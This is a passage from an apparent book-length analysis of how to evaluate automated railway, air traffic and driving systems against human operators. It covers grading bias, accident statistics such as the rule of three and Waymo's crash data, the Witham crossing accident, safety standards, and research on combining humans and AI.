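Consistent grades don't show whether the penalty for unfamiliar solutions is fair. All the instructors in the reliability test came from the same college. If each of them took one grade off any run that departed from the college's technique, they would agree closely and all be wrong in the same way. Adding more instructors from that college would make the average more reliable without removing the bias. A better check would be to have instructors from another country, who teach different techniques, grade the same runs.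 If they ranked the unusual runs higher, at least part of the penalty would reflect local habit.

A railway study shows that people can be consistent while judging something other than the task. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) ran three experiments, each with a different group of 33 non-experts. Participants viewed 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Red patches marked the people a detection system had supposedly found. There was no real system, and Müller placed the patches by hand to control exactly which mistakes appeared.

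Participants rated how well the system had done its job, from 0 to 100. They had learned from an instruction video that the system's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

In the first experiment, sequences with perfect detection scored 95 on average. Those in which the system missed someone who was hard to see scored 66, and those in which it missed someone in plain view scored 54. The missed person's position mattered most. When the system missed a hard-to-see person who was in the train's path and less than 40 metres away, the average rating was 36, compared with 82 when the person was outside the train's path and more than 80 metres away. The gap was nearly as large in the other two experiments.

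The second experiment added false alarms, such as a safety vest marked as a person. False alarms scored 79, compared with 65 for misses. The two kinds of mistake received similar ratings when they involved people or objects outside the train's path and more than 40 metres away.

Ratings also depended on whether participants judged whole sequences or individual images. For misses in plain view, participants gave whole sequences an average of 54 but gave the individual images in them an average of 69, because a few bad images pulled down the rating of the whole sequence. An evaluator who compared one system's image ratings with another's sequence ratings could therefore find a 15-point difference between two equally good systems.

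Participants were supposed to rate detection, but many seem to have rated collision avoidance, worrying most about people in front of the train. That worry is sensible, but the resulting ratings could mislead a developer. A detector that misses 5% of people could be rated lower than one that misses 10% because the people it missed happened to be on the track.

Railway experts might have followed the experiments' instructions better than the participants did, though Müller doubts that training would remove such biases and suspects that experts might weigh danger even more heavily. All three experiments also used the same images, so any peculiarity in them would have affected every result. For example, the sequences with large groups tended to show people in danger, which may be why misses there scored unexpectedly badly.

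The instructors who examined Hawk and Falcon were also briefed on what to ignore. If they were no better at ignoring it than these participants, some of their grades may reflect parts of the job that neither program was supposed to do.

### Three separate scores

An evaluator can reduce these problems by scoring the result, the safety margin and the familiarity of the technique separately. The result covers losses of separation, missed exit heights, fuel and delay in the run. The twin can measure much of this automatically.

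The safety margin covers what could have happened. After each instruction, the evaluator can copy the situation and run it forward several times, with a late pilot response, a different wind or a slower climb, and once with no further instructions. Kent and colleagues designed a program called Mallard to test its own plans this way before acting on them, including against a 15-minute loss of communication. The same test would work for human or machine candidates. Pepper and colleagues list indicators of assured safety separately from the number of losses, although they consider automatic measures insufficient without expert judgement.

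Instructors can grade familiarity by how closely a run follows the technique they teach. The evaluator should then test whether familiarity makes it easier for a controller to take over. One way is to stop the run at a random moment, give a controller 30 seconds to study the screen, and count the conflicts the controller misses after taking over.

The table shows invented results for two runs:

| | Conventional run | Unusual run |
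| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses of separation | 0 | 0 |
| Extra distance flown | 60 nautical miles | 35 nautical miles |
| Disturbed replays that led to a loss of separation | 9 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| Familiarity grade (out of 4) | 4 | 2 |
| Conflicts missed after a takeover | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

An instructor giving one overall grade might well prefer the conventional run. Separate scores show that the unusual run is clearly better while the program stays in control but worse when a person has to take over. NATS could then decide whether a better display would solve the takeover problem or whether the program should use simpler manoeuvres. If controllers missed only one conflict in 20 after either run, the low familiarity grade would not be a reason to fail the program.

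Railways could use the same scores for route setting, with the result measured mainly by delay. To measure the margin, an evaluator could rerun each plan with a train that fails at the platform and count how often other trains get stuck behind it. A signaller could then take over halfway through the disruption, while the telephone is ringing.

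## Comparing safety when accidents are rare

A railway can compare the punctuality of a machine and its operators within weeks because every train provides a measurement. Accidents provide almost none. If x independent accidents happen in some period, the count has a standard error of about √x, so a small count says little about the underlying rate. To know a rate to within 20% either way, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs

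(1.96/0.2)² = 96 events.

A busy railway line may have 96 late trains in a day, but it would take centuries to have 96 fatal collisions, and any responsible railway would stop the trial after the first collision.

### What a clean record proves

Most trials of a control system will end without an accident, so the evaluator has to know what a count of zero means. Let λ be the true accident rate per unit of exposure, such as a mile or an hour of operation, and let N be the exposure in the trial. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λN). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

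e^(−λN) = 0.05

λN = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

λ ≈ 3/N.

If a system runs for N days without an accident, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its accident rate is at most about 3/N per day, because at any higher rate the trial would have had at least one accident more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a program that runs a station for 300 days without an accident has shown only that it causes no more than about one every 100 days.

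If no accidents have occurred, the bound depends only on the exposure, so a mediocre system that was lucky for 300 days has the same bound as a perfect one. One accident raises the bound to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N.

### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. For 3/N to fall to that rate, the cars must drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

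Even a safe car may not get that far without a death:

| True death rate of the automated car | Chance of 275 million miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| One-fifth | 55% |
| One-tenth | 74% |

A car twice as safe as human drivers would fail this test 78% of the time. The test protects the public from dangerous cars, but it also rejects many good ones.

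A trial that allows for some deaths takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a trial needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. If the cars are 5% safer, the trial needs 215 billion miles. The human death rate would also change during the trial, and it has already fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement in the injury rate.

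A driving test is no way round the problem. RAND testimony on automated vehicles accepts that a road test could show that a car has basic driving skills, but not how safely it performs. (The air traffic control exam has the same limitation.)

### What 271 million miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

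The total is almost exactly RAND's figure, but it doesn't establish how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND's figure applies only if no deaths occur in the 275 million miles, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. RAND's national rate also covers all roads and vehicles, including motorways and motorcycles, whereas Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles on surface streets.

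For less severe outcomes there is now plenty of evidence. The counts below follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The gap is so large that having only three crashes to count hardly matters. The 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. For any reported injury, the interval for the reduction is 79% to 85%. Both calculations treat the human figures as exact.

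Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and lists a 100% reduction for each. The rule of three shows how different these three results are:

| City | Miles | Upper bound, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

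In Los Angeles, Waymo is clearly safer by this measure. In Atlanta, its cars could be more dangerous than human drivers and still have a clean record at this stage. Austin is borderline. (With a two-sided interval, which Waymo uses, the upper end is 3.7/N, and Austin becomes undecided too.)

### Matching the human figures

These comparisons depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo takes its benchmark from police records in the counties where its cars operate, then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't match the benchmark to the time of day its cars drive because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

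Waymo must report crashes that many human drivers wouldn't. The American road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for reported injuries to account for them. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, but it depends on police reports that Waymo must request, and a crash without one counts as unknown. Even if five more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 86%.

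Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles can also mislead. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. When two human-driven cars collide, the human mileage total includes both cars' miles, so both should count as crashed vehicles. In a comparison with Waymo's cars, dividing crashes by miles would make the human crash rate look 44% lower than it is.

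The human benchmark here is the average of all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo has a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo collected the crash data, chose the method and published the result. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, but it is also Waymo's own research. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has since separately analysed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its report, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

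The injury figure is very close to Waymo's. But the results for all police-reportable crashes vary by city, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, over a longer period. Its cars may avoid serious collisions there much better than minor ones.

The institute's researchers also had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they chose only 22% of the 736 they considered from all companies. Their analysis is independent, but it relies on Waymo for both the mileage and the crash reports. IIHS criticises the federal reporting system for not requiring mileage. Companies other than Waymo don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash.

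### Why a train control system can't do the same

Waymo's record combines data from many cars running the same driving software, and injuries on city streets are frequent enough to provide a benchmark, but a route-setting system has neither advantage.

Suppose signallers' routing decisions lead to a fatal accident once in every 500 years of operation at a signalling centre. This figure is invented, and the real one would be very hard to estimate. To show that ARS was no worse, the railway would need 1,500 years of operation without such an accident, which would take 136 years at the 11 centres that had ARS in 2010. Showing a small improvement would take much longer.

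Each centre has its own weights and rules, so a clean record at Liverpool Street is little evidence that York's rules are free of faults. Software updates cause a similar problem. Waymo pools data from all its releases, which is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect on road safety but weakens the evidence about the current version. A railway that changed its software every five years would never collect enough exposure on any version to judge its safety.

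Some safety targets are far too strict to demonstrate by running the system. European railway rules use a target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours for technical systems whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single installation.

### Evidence other than accidents

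Railways therefore rely on indirect evidence, and each kind needs an assumption to connect it with accidents.

Precursors are events that could have led to an accident, such as a train passing a red signal. They are much more common than accidents, so an evaluator can compare their rates sooner. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) treats them as evidence about the same risks that accidents reveal. RAIB's *Near miss at Worlingham user worked crossing, Suffolk, 8 June 2020* discusses the near miss alongside an earlier accident in which a signaller let someone cross without enough time before the train arrived.

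An evaluator who compares a machine with operators in this way must assume that precursors, such as near misses, turn into accidents equally often for both. Suppose operators have 100 near misses a year and one in 1,000 becomes an accident, while the machine has 50 and one in 200 becomes an accident. The machine has half as many near misses but causes 0.25 accidents a year, compared with the operators' 0.1. This could easily happen, because an operator who makes a mistake may notice it and call the driver, while a program may continue without detecting its error.

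In fault injection, testers deliberately give the system missing, late or false data and watch what it does. If 1,000 randomly chosen faults produce no dangerous result, the rule of three puts the dangerous share at no more than 0.3%. A system that meets 20 such faults a year in service could then produce up to 0.06 dangerous results a year, or about one every 17 years. Lowering that bound to one every 1,000 years would take 60,000 injected faults with no dangerous result, which is feasible in a simulator that runs by itself. These bounds assume that the injected faults are a fair sample of those that will occur, but testers can't include faults that nobody has thought of.

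The people who take over when automation disconnects need testing too. Bickell cites Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Its airspeed sensors had iced up, a known fault, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then failed to work out what was happening in time. A test that ended when the autopilot correctly disconnected would have counted the flight as a success.

Hazard analysis starts from a list of what could go wrong. Engineers estimate how often each hazard will arise, how often it will end in an accident and how many people it will harm. The method can cover events that have never happened. But the total risk estimate leaves out any hazard that isn't on the list, and engineers can't detect the omission from the calculation.

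Formal proof covers every case instead of a sample. Suppose routes A and B conflict, and the interlocking sets either one only if the other is not set. At the start, neither is set. From there the system can reach "only A" or "only B", and from each of those it can only return to "neither". It can never reach "both", however many requests arrive and whoever sends them. Real interlockings have too many states to list by hand, so software checks in the same way that the safe condition holds at the start and that no permitted step breaks it.

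The proof therefore covers both ARS and signallers, but it depends on the model matching the installed equipment and on the proven condition being the right one. The data missing at Milton Keynes in 2008 concerned several adjoining interlockings, so checking each interlocking separately might not have revealed the gap.

### The crossing near Witham

The 2013 accident near Witham shows what can go wrong when an interlocking works as specified. RAIB's *Fatal accident at Motts Lane level crossing, Witham, Essex* (2014) gives a fuller and more cautious account than the summary mentioned earlier.

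The crossing is 700 metres beyond Witham station. The law required its lights to turn red at least 40 seconds before the fastest train arrived. For a train that stopped at the station, the interlocking could delay the red lights until 75 seconds after the train reached the platform, but only if the route ahead was already set when the train arrived. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) was programmed to set the route only after the train arrived, so the lights turned red without this delay.

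The "non-stopping" setting, which some signallers used for every train heading away from London, turned the lights red before the train reached the station.

| Routing of a train that stops at Witham | Red light before the train reaches the crossing |
| --- | --- |
| Signaller sets the route early, "stopping" setting | 44 seconds |
| ARS sets the route, "stopping" setting | More than 1½ minutes |
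| "Non-stopping" setting | More than 3½ minutes |

ARS was worse than a signaller following the designers' intentions, but better than some signallers in practice. Those signallers had sensible reasons for not using the "stopping" setting. It sent trains towards a red signal, which signallers try to avoid, and drivers of late trains had asked for a clear run through the station. An evaluator who measured delay and signals passed at red could have rated the signallers' habit as an improvement. Nobody had told the signallers how it affected the crossing, which had no public telephone that people could use to complain.

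In the busiest two hours of the morning or evening, the lights were probably red for about 50 minutes in total, and occasionally for eight minutes at a stretch. People often saw a red light when the only train in sight was standing at the platform, which helps explain why some relied on their own judgement.

On 24 January 2013, a man cycling to a night shift rode onto the crossing in front of a train travelling at almost 100 miles per hour. The train was not due to stop at Witham, and the lights had been red for 45 seconds, which is normal. RAIB considers it only a possibility that he ignored the lights because he was used to long waits. It was dark, and he may not have noticed the train's headlight among the station lights.

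If the railway had compared accidents by how each train's route was set, it would have learned nothing from this accident about the effect of the long closures. Any effect they had came through habits people had formed while waiting for other trains.

A formal proof would not have found the problem, because the rule set a minimum warning time but no maximum, so an eight-minute warning satisfied it. Fault injection would not have found it either, because no component failed. Network Rail's risk model for level crossings did not account for how long the lights stayed red, and some of its inputs were badly wrong. The 2007 assessment assumed 54 trains a day when there were about 260. Estimates of daily users, based on counts that lasted an hour or less, ranged from 95 to 675, while RAIB put the true number at 200 to 300. Even so, the model ranked the crossing as high-risk, and an assessment in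 2003 had already recommended a bridge.

Watching people use the crossing would have been the most direct check. RAIB's inspectors did this for two hours, but only after signallers had gone back to the correct setting. Of 56 users, seven crossed on red, all during a single closure of 4 minutes 39 seconds. One closure is weak evidence, but a German study of road crossings that RAIB cites also found more crossing on red when waits were longer, with 18% of pedestrians doing so when the wait was under 30 seconds and 38% when it was 40 to 60 seconds.

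Network Rail (2016) later told its signalling engineers that the automatic and manual "stopping" controls had conflicted. An evaluator of any routing system can look for such conflicts by listing everyone who is affected by a route but not controlled by the interlocking, then measuring what the new system changes for them. At Witham, someone would have had to stand at the gate with a stopwatch, and RAIB found no evidence that any Network Rail staff had done so.

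### Which standard to meet

A regulator has to say how safe is safe enough, and the existing rules choose different comparators.

The European Union's common safety method for railways lets a company justify a change by comparing it with a "similar reference system". The reference must have proved acceptably safe in use, and must have similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions. If the new system differs, the company must show that it is at least as safe. The company can instead follow recognised codes of practice or estimate the risk explicitly.

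This avoids waiting for accidents by using the existing record of a similar system. Its weakness is that two systems can seem similar but differ in ways that affect safety. The trouble near Witham came from how ARS interacted with the local interlocking and its 75-second delay, so ARS at another centre would have been a misleading reference. A signaller is even harder to use as a reference, because no specification lists everything signallers do, such as noticing that a driver sounds confused on the telephone.

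France's GAMAB rule (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Because the rule applies to total risk, a new system may be worse for one hazard if it is sufficiently better for others.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. If removing those crashes cut the death rate by the same proportion, it would fall from 1.09 to about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and RAND's figure of 275 million miles would rise to about 466 million. The death rate for careful and competent drivers would be lower still, because they also avoid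 speeding and looking at their phones.

Comparing automated systems with careful drivers seems the most reasonable standard, but it is also the hardest to test. If careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, Waymo would still have 90% fewer. A system that was 20% safer than the average driver could well fail the British standard while meeting one based on the average.

### Accidents that a person would have avoided

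Suppose human control of some system leads to 100 deaths over a long period. Automation would prevent 60 of them but cause 20 others that any competent person would have avoided, so the total would fall to 60. GAMAB would allow this, and there is a strong argument for allowing it, since rejecting the automation would mean 40 more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues that early use also improves the technology faster and could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time.

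One objection is that automation may change who dies. If the 60 people saved were mostly drunk drivers and the 20 new victims are children on a crossing, risk has moved onto people who gained nothing from automation and never agreed to it. A regulator can limit this by requiring fewer total deaths and also capping the increase in risk for any one group.

A machine's mistakes are also correlated. A signaller who misunderstands a rule endangers one area, but a software fault can be present at every centre that runs the software. One update can then remove the fault everywhere, whereas retraining one signaller doesn't correct the others. Whether this correlation helps or hurts overall depends on how quickly the railway finds the fault, which is a reason to introduce new software at a few centres first.

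Public reaction also affects the total number of deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that the backlash after a crash by an immature driverless car could stop the industry. In that case, releasing the cars early would lead to more deaths, even if they were safer than human drivers.

Refusing an imperfect machine also carries risks. In 2012, the crossing at Hockham Road got lights that told users whether it was safe to cross. Network Rail later switched them off because it doubted the system's safety integrity, so users had to telephone the signaller instead. According to RAIB (2017), a signaller who had lost track of a train then gave someone permission to cross without enough time, and a collision followed. One accident can't show whether the lights would have failed more often than signallers do, but the decision to switch them off needed an estimate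 of the risk both with and without them.

New kinds of accident are also easy to miss. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and had its software drive in simulation. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This test uses only crashes that people had, so it can't reveal one that only a machine would cause. Waymo's road data are better for that because they include whatever crashes occurred. Injury crashes at junctions are down 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%, so any weakness is more likely to involve rear-end crashes.

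Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the police data. If one of its cars stops abruptly and two others collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count. The comparison is fair only if automated and human drivers provoke such collisions equally often.

On roads, there is now enough data on total harm that a few strange accidents don't change the comparison, at least for injuries. On a railway, the claim that automation reduces total harm will usually rest on hazard analysis, so an accident that a signaller would have avoided is evidence that the analysis left something out. The railway should then recalculate the total before relying on it again.

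## When automation adds value

Automation that is safe enough to install may still not make trains run better. Whether it does depends on the task, the information and objective the program is given, and what the railway allows it to do.

### Many interacting choices and little time

Liebhold concludes that automated dispatching has significant benefits in very complex situations where dispatchers must decide quickly. In the Aachen laboratory, OptDis outperformed the dispatcher by 8 percentage points in light traffic and by about 36 in heavy traffic. A person can compare two or three trains mentally but can't work out how each choice will affect thirty others.

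A dispatcher's need for help varies within a day. On an Italian line, the program developed by Lamorgese and colleagues had to resolve 154 train conflicts in a typical early-morning problem, but only 49 between 4 and 8 in the afternoon. A dispatcher might need the program in the morning and manage well without it later.

Heavy traffic doesn't guarantee that automation will help, however. At Utrecht, the average total delay under a first-come, first-served rule was within five seconds of the average under ROMA. When a simple rule does nearly as well as a long search, a better program is unlikely to reduce delay much further.

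### Inputs that capture what matters

A program can outperform an operator without having all the information the operator has. Paul Meehl's 1954 review covered about 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with expert judges, mostly clinical psychologists. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas used only part of the information available to the clinicians and were still more accurate in almost every study.

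The program needs any fact that would reverse its decision. ARS can weigh every train's lateness correctly and still give priority to one that has broken down, as it did with train 5D11.

Operators can sometimes supply facts the program lacks. In the systems that Lamorgese and colleagues describe, dispatchers can enter delays, cancellations and disruptions by hand, and the program then recalculates. This works as long as entering the fact takes less time than making the decision. During a serious incident, when current information matters most, a dispatcher who is on the telephone may have no time to type, so the program's information may be most out of date.

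### An objective that people accept

In Milan, the developers and the metro's engineers agreed before the trial on how to measure success, so nobody could later dismiss the 8% gain as an improvement in the wrong thing. In Aachen, where there was no such agreement, OptDis's advantage disappeared when only passenger trains were counted, so a railway concerned only with them would have gained nothing from it.

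A railway can check the objective function before buying the program. It could show managers and operators 30 pairs of plans with their predicted delays, ask each group which plan it prefers, and compare the answers with the function's ranking. If both groups disagree with the function in the same cases, engineers can change the weights. If managers and operators disagree with each other, no choice of weights will satisfy both, and the railway has to settle its policy first.

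### Situations like those tested

Balfe and colleagues state that ARS can't be relied on to decide correctly during disruption, because its algorithms don't cover every circumstance and the timetable has changed since engineers designed them. The second reason also applies on days without disruption, since a program can perform worse as the railway changes, even if nobody alters the program.

Small differences between test and operating conditions can also matter. Balfe and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which an automated conflict detector improved the performance of experienced air traffic controllers, but only when it identified every conflict. A supplier who tested such a detector on traffic where it caught every conflict would measure a benefit that controllers would lose once it began to miss some.

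### Freedom to use the better solution

Operating rules may forbid the solution a program finds. Lamorgese and colleagues measured this effect on one Italian line by running their program on the same situations, taken from a week in January 2013, with and without the railway's rules for resolving train conflicts. On average, the program was controlling 86 trains, nine of which were running late.

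| Computed delay at final destination | With the rules | Without the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 5 minutes | 90% | 95% |
| At most 10 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| At most 15 minutes | 93% | 99% |

In a model with 86 trains, lifting the rules puts about four more trains within five minutes of the timetable and reduces the number more than 15 minutes late from about six to one. No real train ran to the unrestricted plans.

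The same program produced both columns, so the difference between them comes from the rules. Lifting the rules allows more solutions, but a dispatcher might not find the good ones without a program to search them. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would also need results for dispatchers working without the program, both with and without the rules. If those dispatchers went from 88% to 92% when the rules were lifted, the railway could get much of the improvement by changing its rulebook.

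The rules may also have benefits that the model leaves out. For example, a simple rule about which train waits lets the next dispatcher along the line predict what is coming. Letting a program propose any workable solution also doesn't guarantee better service. The program at Stavanger could do this, but its developers have published no measured improvement in punctuality there.

### Formulas and experts

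Meehl's conclusion has held up well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The two were probably close in most of the others, since mechanical methods equalled or beat experts in almost all of the 136 studies covered by Grove and Meehl in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

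Automation can outperform people partly because people are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the 11 test scales, then built a formula for each clinician that applied those weights every time. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

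A dispatcher could lose accuracy in the same way. Suppose she follows a rule that picks the right one of two orders 90% of the time, but through tiredness or distraction she does the opposite in a random 10% of cases. She is then right in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

A program that always followed the operator's rule would be right in 90% of cases, using only the information she has. But if she departs from the rule because a driver has reported a fault, a program that copied the rule without such exceptions would make worse decisions.

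### When intuition is reliable

Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Klein, who studied experts who judge well, agree that two conditions determine whether to trust an expert's intuition. The situation must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had the opportunity to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Klein studied fire commanders whose intuition worked. They usually considered only one plan, ran through it mentally, and changed it if they found a fault. More than ten years of experience let them recognise a workable plan without comparing alternatives. By contrast, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how each would do, but reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. An operator's confidence is therefore poor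 evidence that an override is right.

Dispatchers probably meet both conditions for the conflicts they handle every day. The same trains meet at the same junction, and the dispatcher sees within minutes whether the express was held up. Feedback is worse when a delay spreads into another dispatcher's area hours later, and dispatchers never see what the other choice would have done. A particular kind of disruption, such as the closure of one busy platform, may come up only once or twice in several years.

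Automatic route setting (ARS) is weakest during disruption, but signallers have also had the fewest chances to learn from disruption. This complicates the case for having machines handle routine traffic and experts handle disruption. Simulator practice can provide some of the missing experience, especially if signallers can replay an incident with a different decision and see the result.

Designers can also use operators' intuition to find out which inputs a program lacks. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The same kind of interview might reveal why a signaller expects a certain train to leave late.

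### From prediction to control

Research on formulas applies to train dispatching in some respects. A program gives lateness and priority the same weight at 3 a.m. as at noon, and it doesn't leave out one train while processing ten others.

A dispatcher who sends a freight train forward changes the next decision, unlike a clinician who predicts a relapse, which doesn't affect the next patient's chances. Errors in dispatching can therefore build up. If a program makes 100 decisions in a shift, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a deadlock on a single-track line, it will cause a deadlock in about one shift in ten. That would make it unusable for dispatching, even though 99.9% accuracy would be excellent for a formula in psychology.

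Some errors also do less harm in continuous control than in one-time prediction, because a program that recalculates every minute can correct a poor plan before the trains reach the junction. An evaluator who judged the program by its first plans would therefore overstate the harm.

Researchers can also judge predictions more easily, because they eventually learn whether the patient relapsed, whereas a railway can't see what would have happened if it had run its trains in a different order. For these reasons, a railway can't use an average advantage of 10% in predicting human behaviour to estimate how much delay a dispatching program would save.

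### Human and machine together

If people and machines make different mistakes, a combination could do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined how often this happens. They pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

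The review reports each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score about 2.3 points below the better of the two.

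This comparison is slightly unfair to the human-machine combination, because whichever of the two scored higher alone may have done so partly by luck. If people and machine were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, the higher score would overstate their true ability by about 0.11 standard deviations on average. Luck could therefore explain part of the −0.23, but probably not all of it.

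The average also hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, combining them improved on both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. Two of the experiments used AI systems with the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
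| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in an advisory dispatching system. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

The results were better for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, than for tasks that involved choosing between options, which is most of what dispatching involves. But the review leaves out jobs that a person or a machine can't do alone, and running a busy signalling workstation may be one of them. For those jobs, the useful comparison is between different ways of combining people and machines.

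### What the combination needs

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives mathematically when an operator and a machine together outperform either one alone. Whether they do depends on whether each corrects the other's errors. If every decision on which they agree is kept, the pair outperforms the machine only when the operator overrules it correctly more often than wrongly.

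In the earlier example of 1,000 situations, the machine was right in 950 and the operator in 900. They disagreed in 140 situations. The machine was right in 95 of these and the operator in 45.

| Overrides when the operator is right | Overrides when the machine is right | Right decisions together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 of 45 | 20 of 95 | 960 |
| 30 of 45 | 40 of 95 | 940 |
| 5 of 45 | 5 of 95 | 950 |

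The combination does better than the machine with 20 wrong overrides and worse with 40. In the last row the operator hardly ever intervenes, so he adds nothing. Campagner and colleagues found a version of this problem when they applied their method to seven clinical case studies. They call it the "dominance trap", in which a machine's strong advantage can discourage people from correcting it.

Practice might help people override more selectively. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical experiment had one session, 30 trials and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. In those conditions, the human–AI combination had a g of 0.12 relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, compared with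 −0.17 without feedback.

Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and none of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the gap. The gap was larger where the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may only help people who can find out whether it was right. For dispatchers, feedback would be a replay of both choices after the shift.

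More capable AI hasn't removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people also included the AI alone. AI agents did the review's searching, reading and data extraction, and its human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review also excluded rule-based decision aids, so it has little direct bearing on ARS.

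There are exceptions, including one in a task that resembles dispatching. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on managing stock, where each order affects what is available later. People advised by both a conventional ordering formula and a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, which were people with only the formula and the language model with the formula but no person. The result covers only three sets of demand figures, but it shows that a person can improve results even when decisions are linked.

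### The ironies of automation

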